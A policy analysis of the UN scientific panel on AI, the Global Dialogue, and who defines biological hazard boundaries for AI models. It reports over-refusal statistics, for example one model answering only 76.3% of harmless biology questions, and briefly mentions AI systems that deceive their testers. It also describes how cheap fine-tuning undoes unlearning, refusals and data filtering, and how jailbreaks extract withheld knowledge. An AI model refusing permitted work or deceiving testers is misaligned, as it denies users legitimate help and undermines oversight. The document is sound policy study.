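# The UN Scientific Panel on AI and Proposals for an International Expert Body on AI and Biology

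## Why no international body defines biological hazard for AI models

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts who assess evidence about artificial intelligence for governments. It covers the whole field, and biology is one of many topics, along with jobs and child safety. The Biological Weapons Convention has banned the development and stockpiling of biological weapons since 1975, but it has no standing scientific body, and its drafters did not have software in mind. Neither the panel nor the convention is responsible for deciding which biological knowledge is too dangerous for an AI model to hold or give out.

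The hazard boundary is the line between acceptable and unacceptable knowledge. Each company or laboratory that builds models currently sets its own boundary, and people all over the world use the resulting models.

### Dual use and the two kinds of model

It is hard to separate hazardous biology from the rest because much of the field is dual use, meaning that the same knowledge or tool can serve beneficial and harmful ends. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes how researchers used AI models of proteins during the COVID-19 pandemic to predict which variants of the virus would spread and evade immunity. The predictions helped vaccine developers, but an attacker would want them too. In a starker case from chemistry, researchers switched the goal of a drug-discovery model from minimising toxicity to maximising it, and within hours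 had tens of thousands of candidate poisons.

The danger also depends on who the user is and what they have access to, which a list of forbidden facts cannot capture. Chan and colleagues rate protein design as a moderate risk on its own, and a higher one if the user can also order synthetic DNA or works in a trusted laboratory.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-profit, drew up its *Statement on Biosecurity Risks* with an international group of scientists and policy experts. The statement distinguishes two risks that worry specialists. AI could lower the barriers, so that more people can do what only trained biologists can do now. It could also raise the ceiling, by helping someone design a pathogen worse than anything in nature. A boundary aimed at the first risk has to cover old, published, practical knowledge, while one aimed at the second has to cover the ability to design new things,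 which may not correspond to any single document.

The split roughly matches one between two kinds of AI. A general language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, learns mostly from text and answers in text. It can explain a method, plan an experiment or suggest why one failed. A biological AI model learns from biological data such as protein or gene sequences and returns predictions or new sequences. Evo 2, one of the best known, learned from about nine trillion letters of DNA. Scientists have used it and its predecessor to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the genomes worked in the laboratory.

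Safeguards for biological AI models differ from those for chatbots because a biological model cannot refuse a request. Its input is a string of letters for amino acids or DNA bases, with no request or stated purpose. Developers also tend to publish such models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which lets anyone run and alter a private copy. Chan and colleagues cite a survey that found 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries. The survey examined 57 leading tools closely, and 61.5% of those it classed as potentially dangerous were fully open.

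The two kinds of model are also converging. Language models now operate biological tools on a user's behalf, and Claude has designed proteins that laboratory tests then confirmed. A boundary that covers only one kind of model will miss hazards that arise through the other.

### Where developers apply a boundary

Developers can apply a definition of biological hazard in four ways. They can filter hazardous material out of the training data. They can try to remove hazardous knowledge after training (unlearning). They can train the model to refuse certain requests, often adding separate software that scans questions and answers for anything the refusals miss. And they can set a risk threshold, which describes a dangerous ability that triggers stronger safeguards once tests show the model has it. The threshold applies to what the model can do overall, whereas the other three methods target particular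 knowledge.

None of these safeguards holds for long once the weights are public. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, note that a few hundred steps of further training can undo unlearning or refusals at almost no cost. Filtering the training data lasts longer. The language models in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), which learned from text without dual-use biology, kept their general abilities and withstood up to 10,000 steps of training meant to restore the knowledge. But Maiwald and colleagues estimate that someone with suitable data and the skill to use it could reverse even this filtering for less than $100. In their own experiments on protein models, restoring the lost performance on viral proteins took at most about $80 of computing time.

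Anyone filtering data must also decide what to exclude, and "viruses" is not specific enough. Maiwald and colleagues defined five nested sets: all viruses, those that infect eukaryotes (such as animals, plants and fungi), those that infect humans, recognised pathogens of concern, and influenza A alone. Model developers have made different choices. Evo 2's developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, while the developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, left out a large set of viral proteins. Each team set its hazard boundary without direction from an outside authority.

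### Who draws the line now

Companies publish their thresholds for the biggest general models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which the company describes as voluntary, has one threshold for known weapons and another for novel ones. A model reaches the first if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain a weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage, and deploy it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a similar tier for models that give a novice "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known threat, measured against the tools available in 2021.

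The two companies differ more on novel weapons. Anthropic asks whether a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the world's few leading specialists, who number perhaps in the hundreds. Its baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023, and it is concerned with events at least as bad as COVID-19. OpenAI asks whether the model lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new agent, or whether the model, connected to laboratory equipment, could complete the whole engineering process without human involvement. It defines severe harm in general as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident. A model could plausibly meet one company's threshold but not the other's.

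Developers also change their thresholds. Anthropic put five versions of its policy into effect between February and July 2026, according to its public log (Anthropic, 2026), and the May version revised the threshold for novel weapons. Google DeepMind, which uses "critical capability levels" (Google DeepMind, 2025), added a further category called "tracked levels" in April 2026. This flexibility is partly an advantage, because developers know their models better than anyone and can correct a badly worded threshold in weeks, but they can loosen one just as quickly.

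Law has started to require AI developers to set risk thresholds without specifying what those thresholds should be. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires providers always to assess chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and then to determine whether the level of risk is acceptable. *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, published by AI Frontiers, adds that providers must define measurable risk tiers in advance. This prevents a company from inventing its standard on the day of release, but the company still chooses the standard. The UN panel's *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) describes the thresholds of leading developers as "defined by the developers, without standardized evaluation or external verification".

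Anthropic does not defend this arrangement as ideal. It argues in its policy that total risk depends on every developer, so if careful companies stop while others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace of development. Anthropic thinks the best arrangement is probably for third parties to judge whether each developer's case for safety is adequate. But it envisions national regulation that countries try to harmonise, with auditors and standards organisations filling in meanwhile, and does not call for a world authority.

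### One paper, three policies

Suppose a journal publishes a study of which mutations in a virus's surface protein let it evade the antibodies people already have. Vaccine makers want this information because it helps them choose which strain a new vaccine should target, but someone trying to make an outbreak worse might want it too.

One developer keeps the paper in its training data, on the grounds that any university library has it. A second filters it out, along with thousands of similar papers. A third keeps it but trains its model to decline questions on the subject.

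Each choice is defensible, but each has a different drawback. The first developer's model helps everyone who asks, whatever their intentions. The second developer's model is worse at vaccine questions for all users, including a health ministry in the middle of an epidemic, and special permission can't give users access to knowledge the model never learned. The third developer can give vetted scientists access, but its model still contains the knowledge, and a jailbreak (a prompt written to get round the refusals) may bring it out.

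If all three developers release their models worldwide, a vaccine researcher in Dakar would get full help, poor help or none, depending on which product her institute pays for. Someone with bad intentions would choose the model that gives full help. Senegal's government, like most others, would have had no part in any of the three developers' decisions. The UN panel puts the number of people who use conversational AI every week at over a billion.

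AI models differ widely in which biology questions they refuse to answer. In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) put 542 questions to 52 language models from ten developers. Fifteen specialists wrote the questions, including 398 that they thought a model should refuse to answer for the general public and 144 that they thought it should answer. Refusal rates on the hazardous set ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Only ten of the 398 questions were consistently refused by every model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also refused more of the harmless questions than most models did, answering 76.3% of them while most models answered more than 98%.

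When the team repeated the test in July 2026, weeks after the first run, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate had risen by 28 percentage points and GPT-5.5's had fallen by 15, so a researcher making the same request could have got a different answer.

These numbers include incorrect answers, because Marshall and colleagues counted any substantive reply as an answer. The more permissive models were often older, smaller or less capable, so some of the information they gave may have been wrong. The scoring also treats the fifteen specialists' judgement as correct, but their sorting of questions is itself a hazard boundary, and other experts might have sorted them differently. Marshall and colleagues complain that the field has no clear definition of hazardous information. Proposals exist, such as the five levels for classifying pathogen data in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield,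 Berke and Hanke, 2026), but nobody has the authority to make everyone use one of them.

### Four kinds of international body

"An international body" could mean several things, and it helps to sort them by what they produce.

Assessment panels summarize evidence. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the example most people have in mind. The UN panel is another, and a United Nations explainer, *AI explained*, calls its role "scientific rather than regulatory". The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a separate expert review with a secretariat at the UK's AI Security Institute, also belongs in this category. Given the virology paper, an assessment panel could report how much such papers improve a model's abilities and how well filtering works, but it would not tell anyone to filter.

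Advisory boards advise a particular client, usually a treaty's members or an agency. The World Health Organization runs many such scientific committees. A board could recommend that the paper stay in or come out, but its advice has an effect only if the client is willing and able to act on it.

Standard-setters produce lists and thresholds. The Australia Group, an informal club of exporting countries, keeps common lists of pathogens and toxins whose export its members agree to license. These lists are the nearest thing to an international definition of biological hazard, but the group wrote them for shipments of organisms and equipment, so they don't cover whether a model may train on a published paper.

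Verifiers check whether rules are being followed. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, for example, visit plants and report whether a country is complying with the Chemical Weapons Convention. An equivalent body for AI might check whether a developer had removed the paper, but it could do so only if someone had already decided that the paper should be removed.

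No international body defines biological hazard for AI models because setting that boundary is work for a standard-setter, and the bodies governments have created for AI are assessment panels. Governments could turn a panel into a standard-setter or create a new body, but each step from summarising evidence towards verifying compliance would require states and companies to give up more control.

### Expertise, legitimacy and speed

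An international body that defined biological hazard for AI models would need enough biosecurity expertise to get the definition roughly right, enough legitimacy for governments and companies to accept it, and the ability to revise it as quickly as the models change.

These tests adapt older research on why decision-makers use some scientific advice and ignore the rest. In *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (2002), Cash, Clark and colleagues studied water management in the United States, international agricultural research, El Niño forecasting and North Atlantic fisheries. *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003) brought their argument to a wider audience. The researchers concluded that advice needs to be credible, salient and legitimate. It is credible when users see the information as scientifically plausible and technically adequate, salient when it bears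 on a decision they face and arrives in time, and legitimate when they regard the process as unbiased and fair to their interests and concerns.

Expertise corresponds to credibility, and the term legitimacy is unchanged. Speed is narrower than salience. It covers only timeliness, because assessments of AI seem most likely to lose relevance by going out of date. A careful assessment of last year's models may not apply to this year's.

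One important finding for biology is that an assessment needs a minimum of each quality, and a surplus of one does not make up for a shortage of another. The Global Biodiversity Assessment drew on plenty of science, but the governments it was meant for largely ignored it because it did not address their questions. The early IPCC took great care over peer review, but participants from developing countries still objected that too few of their scientists were involved.

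The other finding is that raising one quality often lowers another. Experts who exclude politicians may look more rigorous but answer the wrong question. Including more governments can make the process fairer but also make the science look negotiated. Cash and colleagues also stress that all three qualities depend on who is judging them. For example, a boundary that satisfies a biosecurity official in Washington may seem to a virologist in Lagos like a restriction on what she is allowed to know.

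The framework fits health reasonably well, and *Scientific Advisory Committees at the World Health Organization* applies it there under the labels quality, relevance and legitimacy. It is harder to apply to weapons, because a body that ruled on dangerous biology would sometimes have to ask for trust while keeping its reasons secret. Farmers, by contrast, can check a rainfall forecast against the rain. Marshall and colleagues have already faced a small version of this problem. They found one hazardous theme that most of the 52 models answered every time, and they decided not to publish what it was.

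## How the UN scientific panel and the Global Dialogue work

Both institutions began as promises in the Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments on digital technology that the General Assembly adopted in September 2024 as part of a wider declaration, the Pact for the Future. The idea of a scientific panel was slightly older. Secretary-General António Guterres set up an advisory body on AI in 2023, and its members spent nearly a year looking for gaps in the international discussion of AI. They concluded that it needed a scientific basis, according to Minkara (2026) of the UN's information centre in Washington.

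Governments took another eleven months to agree on the details, which are in resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025). They adopted it by consensus on 26 August 2025, and it applies only to civilian AI. Under its terms, 40 experts assess the evidence, and governments meet once a year to discuss what to do about it.

### Choosing forty people

The Assembly asked the Secretary-General to run an open call with published criteria and then recommend 40 people for it to appoint. The United Nations (2026) counted more than 2,600 candidates, about 65 for each seat. Because the Secretary-General submits a single list of 40 names for the 40 seats, his office does nearly all of the choosing, and the Assembly can do little more than approve or reject the list.

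Governments could nominate experts, and the Secretary-General had to give their nominations "due consideration", but no government had a right to a seat. That wording looks like a compromise. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, developing countries negotiating as a bloc wanted governments to have a bigger role in nominating experts and a loose link to guide the panel on administration and governance. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence.

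The criteria were expertise in "artificial intelligence and related fields", an interdisciplinary outlook, and balance between regions and between men and women. They do not mention biology, so a virologist would have had to qualify under "related fields". The Assembly also ruled out UN employees and allowed no more than two members with the same nationality or affiliation. China, Germany and the United States each have two members, and the other 34 come from 34 different countries. The cap on affiliation stops one company or university from dominating the panel, but 20 companies with two employees each could in principle fill it. The actual members come from universities, companies, civil society, governments and international organisations.

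The Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, over the opposition of the United States, for a term from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029. The resolution requires two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. The members elected Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who helped develop the methods behind modern AI and who chairs the International AI Safety Report, and Maria Ressa, a Philippine journalist who shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021.

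Members serve in a personal capacity and have the legal status of UN "experts on mission". According to the panel's July report, each has promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source. Candidates had to disclose any financial, professional or personal interests that might affect their impartiality, and members must keep those disclosures up to date. The Assembly did not require anyone to publish the disclosures.

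### What the panel may say

The panel is to produce "one annual policy-relevant but non-prescriptive summary report", and it can also write thematic briefs as it sees fit. It does not need a government to commission a brief, so it could write one on biology whenever its members agreed to.

The panel works from existing research. The UN General Assembly did not ask it to run experiments or test models, and gave it no power to demand data from companies. This matters because much of the best evidence belongs to developers. In the UN transcript of the report's launch on 1 July 2026, Ressa says that developers can see how their systems behave in the real world, while everyone else gets what developers choose to share.

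Reporters at the launch spent much of the hour pressing the two co-chairs for a recommendation. One from Al Jazeera asked why the panel had not proposed an international body to examine new models before release. The question was pointed because only the night before, the US government had restored access to two Anthropic models that it had earlier forced the company to withdraw. Bengio replied that making recommendations was not the panel's role, and would politicise its work and damage its ability to supply evidence. Ressa added that this restraint makes the report usable in Washington, Beijing and Manila alike.

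A reporter from the news agency AFP asked why the panel should concentrate on describing and explaining the science. She said the IPCC had done the same thirty years ago, that it hadn't worked, and that many of its experts have since started telling governments what to do. Bengio answered that facts are different from preferences, and that the facts get distorted when people mix the two. He gave the political wrangling over the IPCC's own summary as an example, and said that people who had seen it had advised the panel to keep science and policy apart. Panel members can still argue for policies elsewhere, and both co-chairs do.

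That is a decent reason for keeping the panel out of policy, but it doesn't address the reporter's worry that good descriptions may lead to nothing. Bengio responded to that worry by pointing to the Global Dialogue, where he said governments have a political mandate to look for agreement.

The distinction between describing and prescribing is also less clear than the co-chairs suggested. The panel wrote that realising AI's benefits safely "requires dedicated investments and policies". Ressa told reporters that the report's strongest directional claim concerned information and democracy, where the most urgent change was to govern the design of systems instead of moderating individual posts. Five days later in Geneva, Balaraman Ravindran, who led the panel's work on security, said the world most urgently needs "rapid coordinated international standards", according to the United Nations' *Setting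 the Scene*, a transcript of the Dialogue's opening sessions. These statements are effectively recommendations. The co-chairs refused only to propose a new institution or to say what governments should commit to.

In biology, the mandate allows the panel to do more than measure how well safeguards work. The panel could compare the companies' risk thresholds, or even describe what tends to happen in fields where companies write their own safety limits. It could not say which threshold is right, which is the decision the hazard boundary requires.

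### Six weeks of drafting

The panel first met in March 2026 and met in person in Madrid in April, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its preliminary report came out on 1 July. Before then, the members held one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 by video. Ressa said that the writing took about a month and a half and that the report's figures ran through May. The IPCC's assessment cycles last six to seven years, and the Council on Foreign Relations points out that such cycles are slow but leave time for extensive review of drafts. The UN panel postponed wider consultation with outside experts until after the preliminary report, and its first comprehensive report is due in 2027.

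Seven working groups divided the work: AI science; uses in areas such as health and farming; the economy; security and the environment; human rights and democracy; culture and child safety; and governance. Biology had no group of its own. Drug discovery and vaccines fell to the group on uses, and biological misuse fell to Ravindran's group on security and the environment, which also had to cover cyberattacks, AI systems that deceive their testers, energy, water and electronic waste. That group had about five people, judging by the colleagues Ravindran thanked in Geneva.

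The report represents a "broad consensus" of the 40 members, and no member has to endorse every point. The disclaimer describes their agreement as "broad, but not unilateral", presumably meaning "not unanimous". Ressa said that when 40 people from different backgrounds have to agree, they build towards the centre, and the most contested findings need the most evidence and negotiation. She described the result as the minimum level of the panel's concern.

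A government will struggle to dismiss a finding it dislikes as the view of a few alarmists if all 40 panel members accept it. But consensus works poorly where the evidence is thin, disputed or partly secret, and the evidence on biological misuse is all three. Suppose 30 members thought that current chatbots already give a novice real help in handling dangerous viruses, and ten thought the studies too weak to show it. A sentence that all 40 could accept might be "AI may lower barriers to misuse". A health minister reading it could not tell how the panel had split or what the disagreement was about.

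One of the main criticisms that Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) make in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* is that the panel published a consensus that hid disagreements, even though it describes its own job as documenting scientific "consensus and disagreements". They want the panel to publish how it reaches conclusions, say what counts as consensus, and present competing views with the reasons for each. The resolution contains no rule for settling disputes among the panel's members.

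Tucker and colleagues also object to the choice of topics. The report emphasizes the most advanced AI and catastrophic risk, with much less on the harms that existing systems already cause, and they note that this matches the research interests of some of the panel's best-known members. They don't doubt those members' integrity, but they object that readers can't tell whether a topic is prominent because the panel judged it important or because of who sits on the panel. A thematic brief on biology would face the same objection, and the panel would need to be able to explain why it chose biology over, say, discrimination in hiring.

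Another of their points, which bears directly on biology, is that the panel relies heavily on developers' results for its claims about what AI can do, even though it warns that developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems. The panel could hardly have avoided this in six weeks, but it could have told readers how it corrected for that reliance.

### Who staffs the panel and who pays

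The UN General Assembly gave the panel no budget of its own. It asked the Secretary-General to find staff "within existing resources and mandates", and encouraged states, companies, foundations and other donors to contribute voluntarily, with the contributions made public. The UN is short of money because many states pay their dues late or only in part. Until the day before the AI report's launch, UN rules also required Guterres to return "unspent" money that the UN had never received. He opened the launch by talking about the UN's finances.

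The panel depends on donors. In the July report, the secretariat writes that the panel could not have carried out its responsibilities without support from the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and from the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund whose money comes from the technology industry.

Tucker and colleagues accept that this is not evidence that anyone has captured the panel. They object that the public knows the donors' names but not the amounts, the conditions, or the split between cash and help in kind. They also find it awkward that money from three high-income governments and a technology fortune funds a body that warns about the concentration of AI in a few rich countries and firms. Money in this field tends to come from the same places. Tech Policy Press, which published their criticism, discloses that it has also received Omidyar grants. Dignum sat on the advisory body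 that recommended creating the panel.

For work on biology, the more practical worry is probably limited capacity. Voluntary contributions can pay for a meeting in Madrid and some editors, but a serious study of biological risk might need specialist staff and secure handling of confidential test results for several years, and a donor can lose interest after one. A donor could also offer money for the subjects it cares about, which would influence the panel's agenda even if nobody changed its text. Tucker and colleagues propose pooled or ring-fenced contributions, so that no single government's support is tied to a particular output. That would address donors' influence on the agenda, but the capacity problem would remain unless the Assembly put the panel into the UN's regular budget, where it would compete with other UN spending.

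The staff come from inside the UN system. The Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, under Amandeep Singh Gill, coordinates the secretariat. Three people from the United Nations University helped with editing and drafting. They answered to the panel on content and to the university on administration. Nine rapporteurs came from UN bodies that deal with culture, telecommunications, human rights, industrial development and peacekeeping. None came from the World Health Organization or the UN's disarmament office, the parts of the system with the most expertise on dangerous pathogens.

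Tucker and colleagues want a firewall between Gill's office and the panel's scientific work because the office has its own policy goals. They also want the panel to publish each member's interests. Practice varies among other bodies. The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' disclosures in a searchable database, the World Health Organization discloses members' interests before meetings and reports, and the IPCC keeps the forms confidential but has a standing committee review them.

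The panel's defence is strongest on the report's text. The panel states that it "exercised full discretion" over the content, and the resolution has no step at which governments approve a draft, whereas governments go through the IPCC's summary line by line. Their formal channel to the UN panel is an exchange with its co-chairs in the General Assembly, up to twice a year, where they can give views but not edits. At the June 2026 session, Bengio said, they asked mostly about the gap between countries with and without AI. Tucker and colleagues say it is unclear whether states can filter the panel's work, but states don't seem to have filtered this report. The critics have the better case on money and personal interests, and publishing the members' forms would take very little effort.

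### Two days in Geneva

The panel's report goes to the Global Dialogue, which the General Assembly created to "discuss international cooperation" and share what has worked. The Dialogue meets for up to two days a year, alternately in Geneva and New York, alongside a larger UN event. The Assembly's president appoints two co-chairs for each meeting, one from a developed country and one from a developing one, and the co-chairs choose the main topics. The co-chairs for the first meeting, on 6 and 7 July 2026, were Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia.

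They consulted for six months and received more than 1,500 written submissions. More than half came from Asia and Africa, and civil society sent more than any other group, according to the Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The groups had different priorities, which matters for biosecurity. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a briefing for a policy forum on AI, reports that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Capacity-building here means helping countries that lack the computers, data and skills to use AI well.

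The programme had four themes:

- opportunities and implications of AI
- divides between countries in access and capacity
- safe, secure and trustworthy AI
- human rights

Biological misuse would fit best under the third theme, though the organisers subtitled it "interoperability and compatibility of approaches", which suggests a discussion about making different countries' rules work together. According to the timetable in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the safety discussion had three hours on the second morning, at the same time as the human rights discussion, so a delegation with only one AI specialist had to choose between them. The panel had one hour on the first day to present its report. Speeches by governments and other participants, and a session comparing existing AI initiatives, filled most of the remaining time.

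Attendance figures vary widely. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page lists 163 national delegations. CADE, a civil-society alliance that follows digital policy, gives the same figure in *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*, along with more than 3,000 participants and over 60 ministers. At an event straight afterwards, the co-chairs put attendance at 2,200 people from over 100 countries, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026). The EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, reported more than 4,200 people from over 170 countries in *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026). Some of the higher figures may count people who registered, since Gill told the opening session that more than 4,000 had done so. By the UN's own figure, about 30 of its 193 members sent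 no delegation, although several speakers talked about every nation being at the table.

The United States took part at working level, through a senior adviser from the White House science office who spoke about AI adoption and economic growth. The European Commission sent the head of its digital department, who stressed the need for a credible, independent scientific baseline. These remarks endorsed the panel but did not commit anyone to act on its work.

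Biology had a small part in the opening sessions. Guterres named safety, human rights, capacity and transparency as his priorities. He called for a child-safety pledge from AI companies and a ban on autonomous weapons, even though he acknowledged that the Dialogue covers only civilian AI. Ravindran's presentation of the security findings covered cyberattacks, deceptive AI systems, fake media and environmental damage. Neither speaker mentioned biological weapons, although the panel's executive summary names biotechnology as one area where novices might misuse AI.

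### The co-chairs' summary

The resolution requires only one document from each Dialogue, a summary written by the co-chairs. It describes what they heard, including where they thought people agreed. Governments don't negotiate or vote on the text, and it doesn't commit them to anything.

The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas of "emerging convergence" that López and Tammsaar identified. The first is that AI holds great promise but has wide-ranging effects, and that countries need capacity as well as access. The second is that gaps in infrastructure, computing power and skills determine which countries can develop AI and benefit from it. The third is that human rights, and children's safety in particular, need protection at every stage. The fourth is that no government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

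The co-chairs' list of points of agreement does not include biological risk. Speakers may still have raised it, since the list doesn't record everything they said, but the co-chairs either did not see governments converging on it or did not think it important enough to single out. The list does include child safety, which the Secretary-General had pushed for and which came with stories of harm that every delegation could understand.

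Five civil-society coalitions wanted the co-chairs to include "red lines", uses of AI that governments should prohibit outright. CADE's *Civil society read-out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue* reports that their list included AI that enhances chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats, along with mass surveillance and social scoring. None of the four areas of convergence contains a prohibition. Even if the co-chairs had accepted the idea, a ban on AI that "enhances" biological threats would still have needed a definition of enhancement, which is hard to write. For example, it is unclear whether a model that explains a published virology paper would count.

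### Complaints about the format

Many of the complaints come from people who want the Dialogue to succeed. The same civil-society coalitions asked for help with visas for participants from developing countries, at least two weeks' notice for speakers, and another way to contribute for people who don't get to speak. Participants at the event after the Dialogue wanted more openness about who shapes the agenda and what happens to the submissions. López had already told the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, that the Dialogue's credibility came from an open and participatory process. The number and origin of the submissions partly support her claim, but they don't show how 1,500 documents were turned into four themes.

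A deeper complaint is that the Dialogue produces little. In a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues, some experts found the Geneva meeting abstract and high-level. Several took a "glass-half-full" view, and more than one saw the meeting as the first real chance for developing countries to shape global AI governance. In January, the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) had already proposed a roadmap to address the problem by setting priorities for the Dialogue and turning them into a sequence of practical steps. Tammsaar described a more modest purpose when he opened the meeting, which was to understand differences better, find areas of convergence and collect good practice. Gill urged patience, saying that inclusion and dialogue both take more than one meeting.

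Tammsaar's description matches the resolution more closely than some of the grander speeches did. It also shows a gap in the design, because the panel leaves decisions to the Dialogue, which has no way of making them. Ressa said at the report's launch that "the prescribing happens next week in Geneva", when states would sit down with the evidence, but states there had no text to negotiate and no procedure for adopting one. This may not matter much for broad subjects such as skills or infrastructure, where countries can act separately on what they learned. It matters more for a common hazard boundary, which requires many governments and companies to agree on the same limit.

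### New York in May 2027

The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, alongside a UN forum on science and technology for development. The panel's next annual report will feed into the Dialogue. On 16 October 2026 the President of the General Assembly appointed its co-chairs, Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of the Republic of Korea. Gill's office will take over coordination from the ITU and UNESCO, which ran the secretariat in Geneva. It will then coordinate both the panel's secretariat and the meeting that receives the panel's work, which makes the firewall that Tucker and colleagues want harder to build.

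The UN General Assembly asked Williams and Cha, the co-chairs of the second Dialogue, to hold consultations among governments and agree on "common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance, a task their predecessors did not have. This is the nearest thing to a negotiated result in the resolution. It is also the most obvious opening for biology, since a government could press for it as a priority area. The co-chairs have to take into account the summary from Geneva, which gives such a government little to build on, but also contributions from others. The panel's planned thematic briefs would not help much, as they concern the environment, child safety and how well governance instruments work.

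Even success in New York would be a small step. If governments agreed that AI and biological risk deserves joint attention, their agreement would go into a review of the Global Digital Compact during the General Assembly session that opens in September 2027. Someone would still have to propose an institution, pay for it and give it the authority to define the boundary.

In the same review, the Assembly may decide whether to continue the panel and the Dialogue. Tanner and colleagues record that participants in their discussion noticed a mismatch between the panel members' three-year terms and the Dialogue's mandate to meet only once more. If governments let the Dialogue lapse but keep the panel, its members could go on reporting until February 2029 without an annual meeting of governments to report to.

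## What the UN panel has said about biological risk, and the evidence behind it

The United Nations published the panel's preliminary report in July 2026. The report is nearly 60 pages long, and four of its sentences concern the misuse of biology.

The panel's most substantial statement on biological risk is in section 4.1, which lists subjects where the panel "cannot yet draw confident scientific conclusions". One is the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies by non-state actors, from lone individuals to terrorist groups. The panel writes that studies show AI is steadily reducing the expertise needed to develop and deploy bioengineered agents. But it says the extent of the risk, and the conditions under which it could lead to a deliberate pandemic, "remain poorly understood".

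Two of the other sentences mention biology only in passing. One, in the executive summary, lists biotechnology fifth among six areas of misuse. The other, in a box about cyberattacks, says that advanced models might also help private actors with biological threats. The fourth sentence limits the panel's mandate.

The panel writes more about AI's benefits for biology than about biological risk. AlphaFold, an AI system, has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins, and over 3 million researchers use its predictions. The panel credits it with speeding up work on drugs, vaccines and antibiotic resistance, but doesn't connect these benefits to the risks. It explains the dual-use problem at length for cyberattacks, citing specific software flaws and test scores, but never applies the same reasoning to protein design.

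Some of this imbalance is excusable. Researchers can prove that a software flaw exists and describe it publicly once the maker has fixed it, but nobody can responsibly do the same with a pathogen.

The lack of sources is harder to excuse. The report has more than 380 references, but none for the phrase "studies show". The only source the panel cites on biological misuse is a 2025 update to the International AI Safety Report. When the panel was writing, researchers had already published two much larger trials of whether AI helps novices with biology, with conflicting results.

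### The military exclusion

Resolution 79/325 restricts the panel and the Global Dialogue to the "non-military domain" and excludes "artificial intelligence for military purposes" from their activities. In section 4.2 the panel infers that malicious use of chemical and biological technologies is outside its mandate to the extent that it concerns the military domain, but it doesn't explain how it would decide which uses do.

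The resolution's two phrases suggest different tests, with "domain" pointing to who is doing the work and "purposes" to what the work is for. The two tests would classify an amateur the same way, and likewise an army weapons laboratory, but they would give different answers for most cases in between.

| Case | Judged by who does the work | Judged by what it is for |
|---|---|---|
| An amateur uses a chatbot to try to make a pathogen | Inside the mandate | Inside |
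| An army laboratory uses a protein model to design a weapon | Outside | Outside |
| A civilian state institute secretly does the same | Inside | Outside |
| A militia plans an attack with a foreign army's money | Inside | Probably outside |
| An army laboratory predicts virus variants for a vaccine | Outside | Probably inside |

The Soviet Union ran much of its biological weapons programme through Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation, so a secret programme in a civilian institute has a precedent. Because the Biological Weapons Convention bans these weapons outright, any member that builds them has good reason to hide the work in this way. To rule such an institute outside its mandate, the panel would first have to find that the institute was doing military work, which amounts to accusing a government of breaking the treaty. The panel is very unlikely to make such an accusation,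 because it avoids even making recommendations in order to stay out of politics.

The militia is a non-state actor, so it fits the wording of section 4.1, but it may be fighting on behalf of another country, and the panel might not be able to find out where its money came from. Defensive research is also hard to classify, because an army medical laboratory can run the same model on the same data as a university and publish in the same journals.

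The exclusion probably limits the panel less than it seems to. A trial of whether AI helps novices gives the same result whether a student or a soldier later misuses the model, so the panel could review nearly all such research as evidence about civilian models.

An assessment that covers only private actors would leave out more of what NTI calls raising the ceiling, which is the use of AI to design pathogens worse than natural ones. The people best placed to do this are trained teams with money and laboratories, and many of them work for governments.

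The exclusion doesn't explain why the panel wrote so little about biology, though. Armies use cyberattacks too, and the panel covered those in detail.

### Thematic briefs since July

The panel could return to biology in a thematic brief. Besides the three briefs it had planned in July, it listed AI in space, quantum technology, the courts and financial markets as possible subjects. Biology wasn't on the list, but the panel left the list open.

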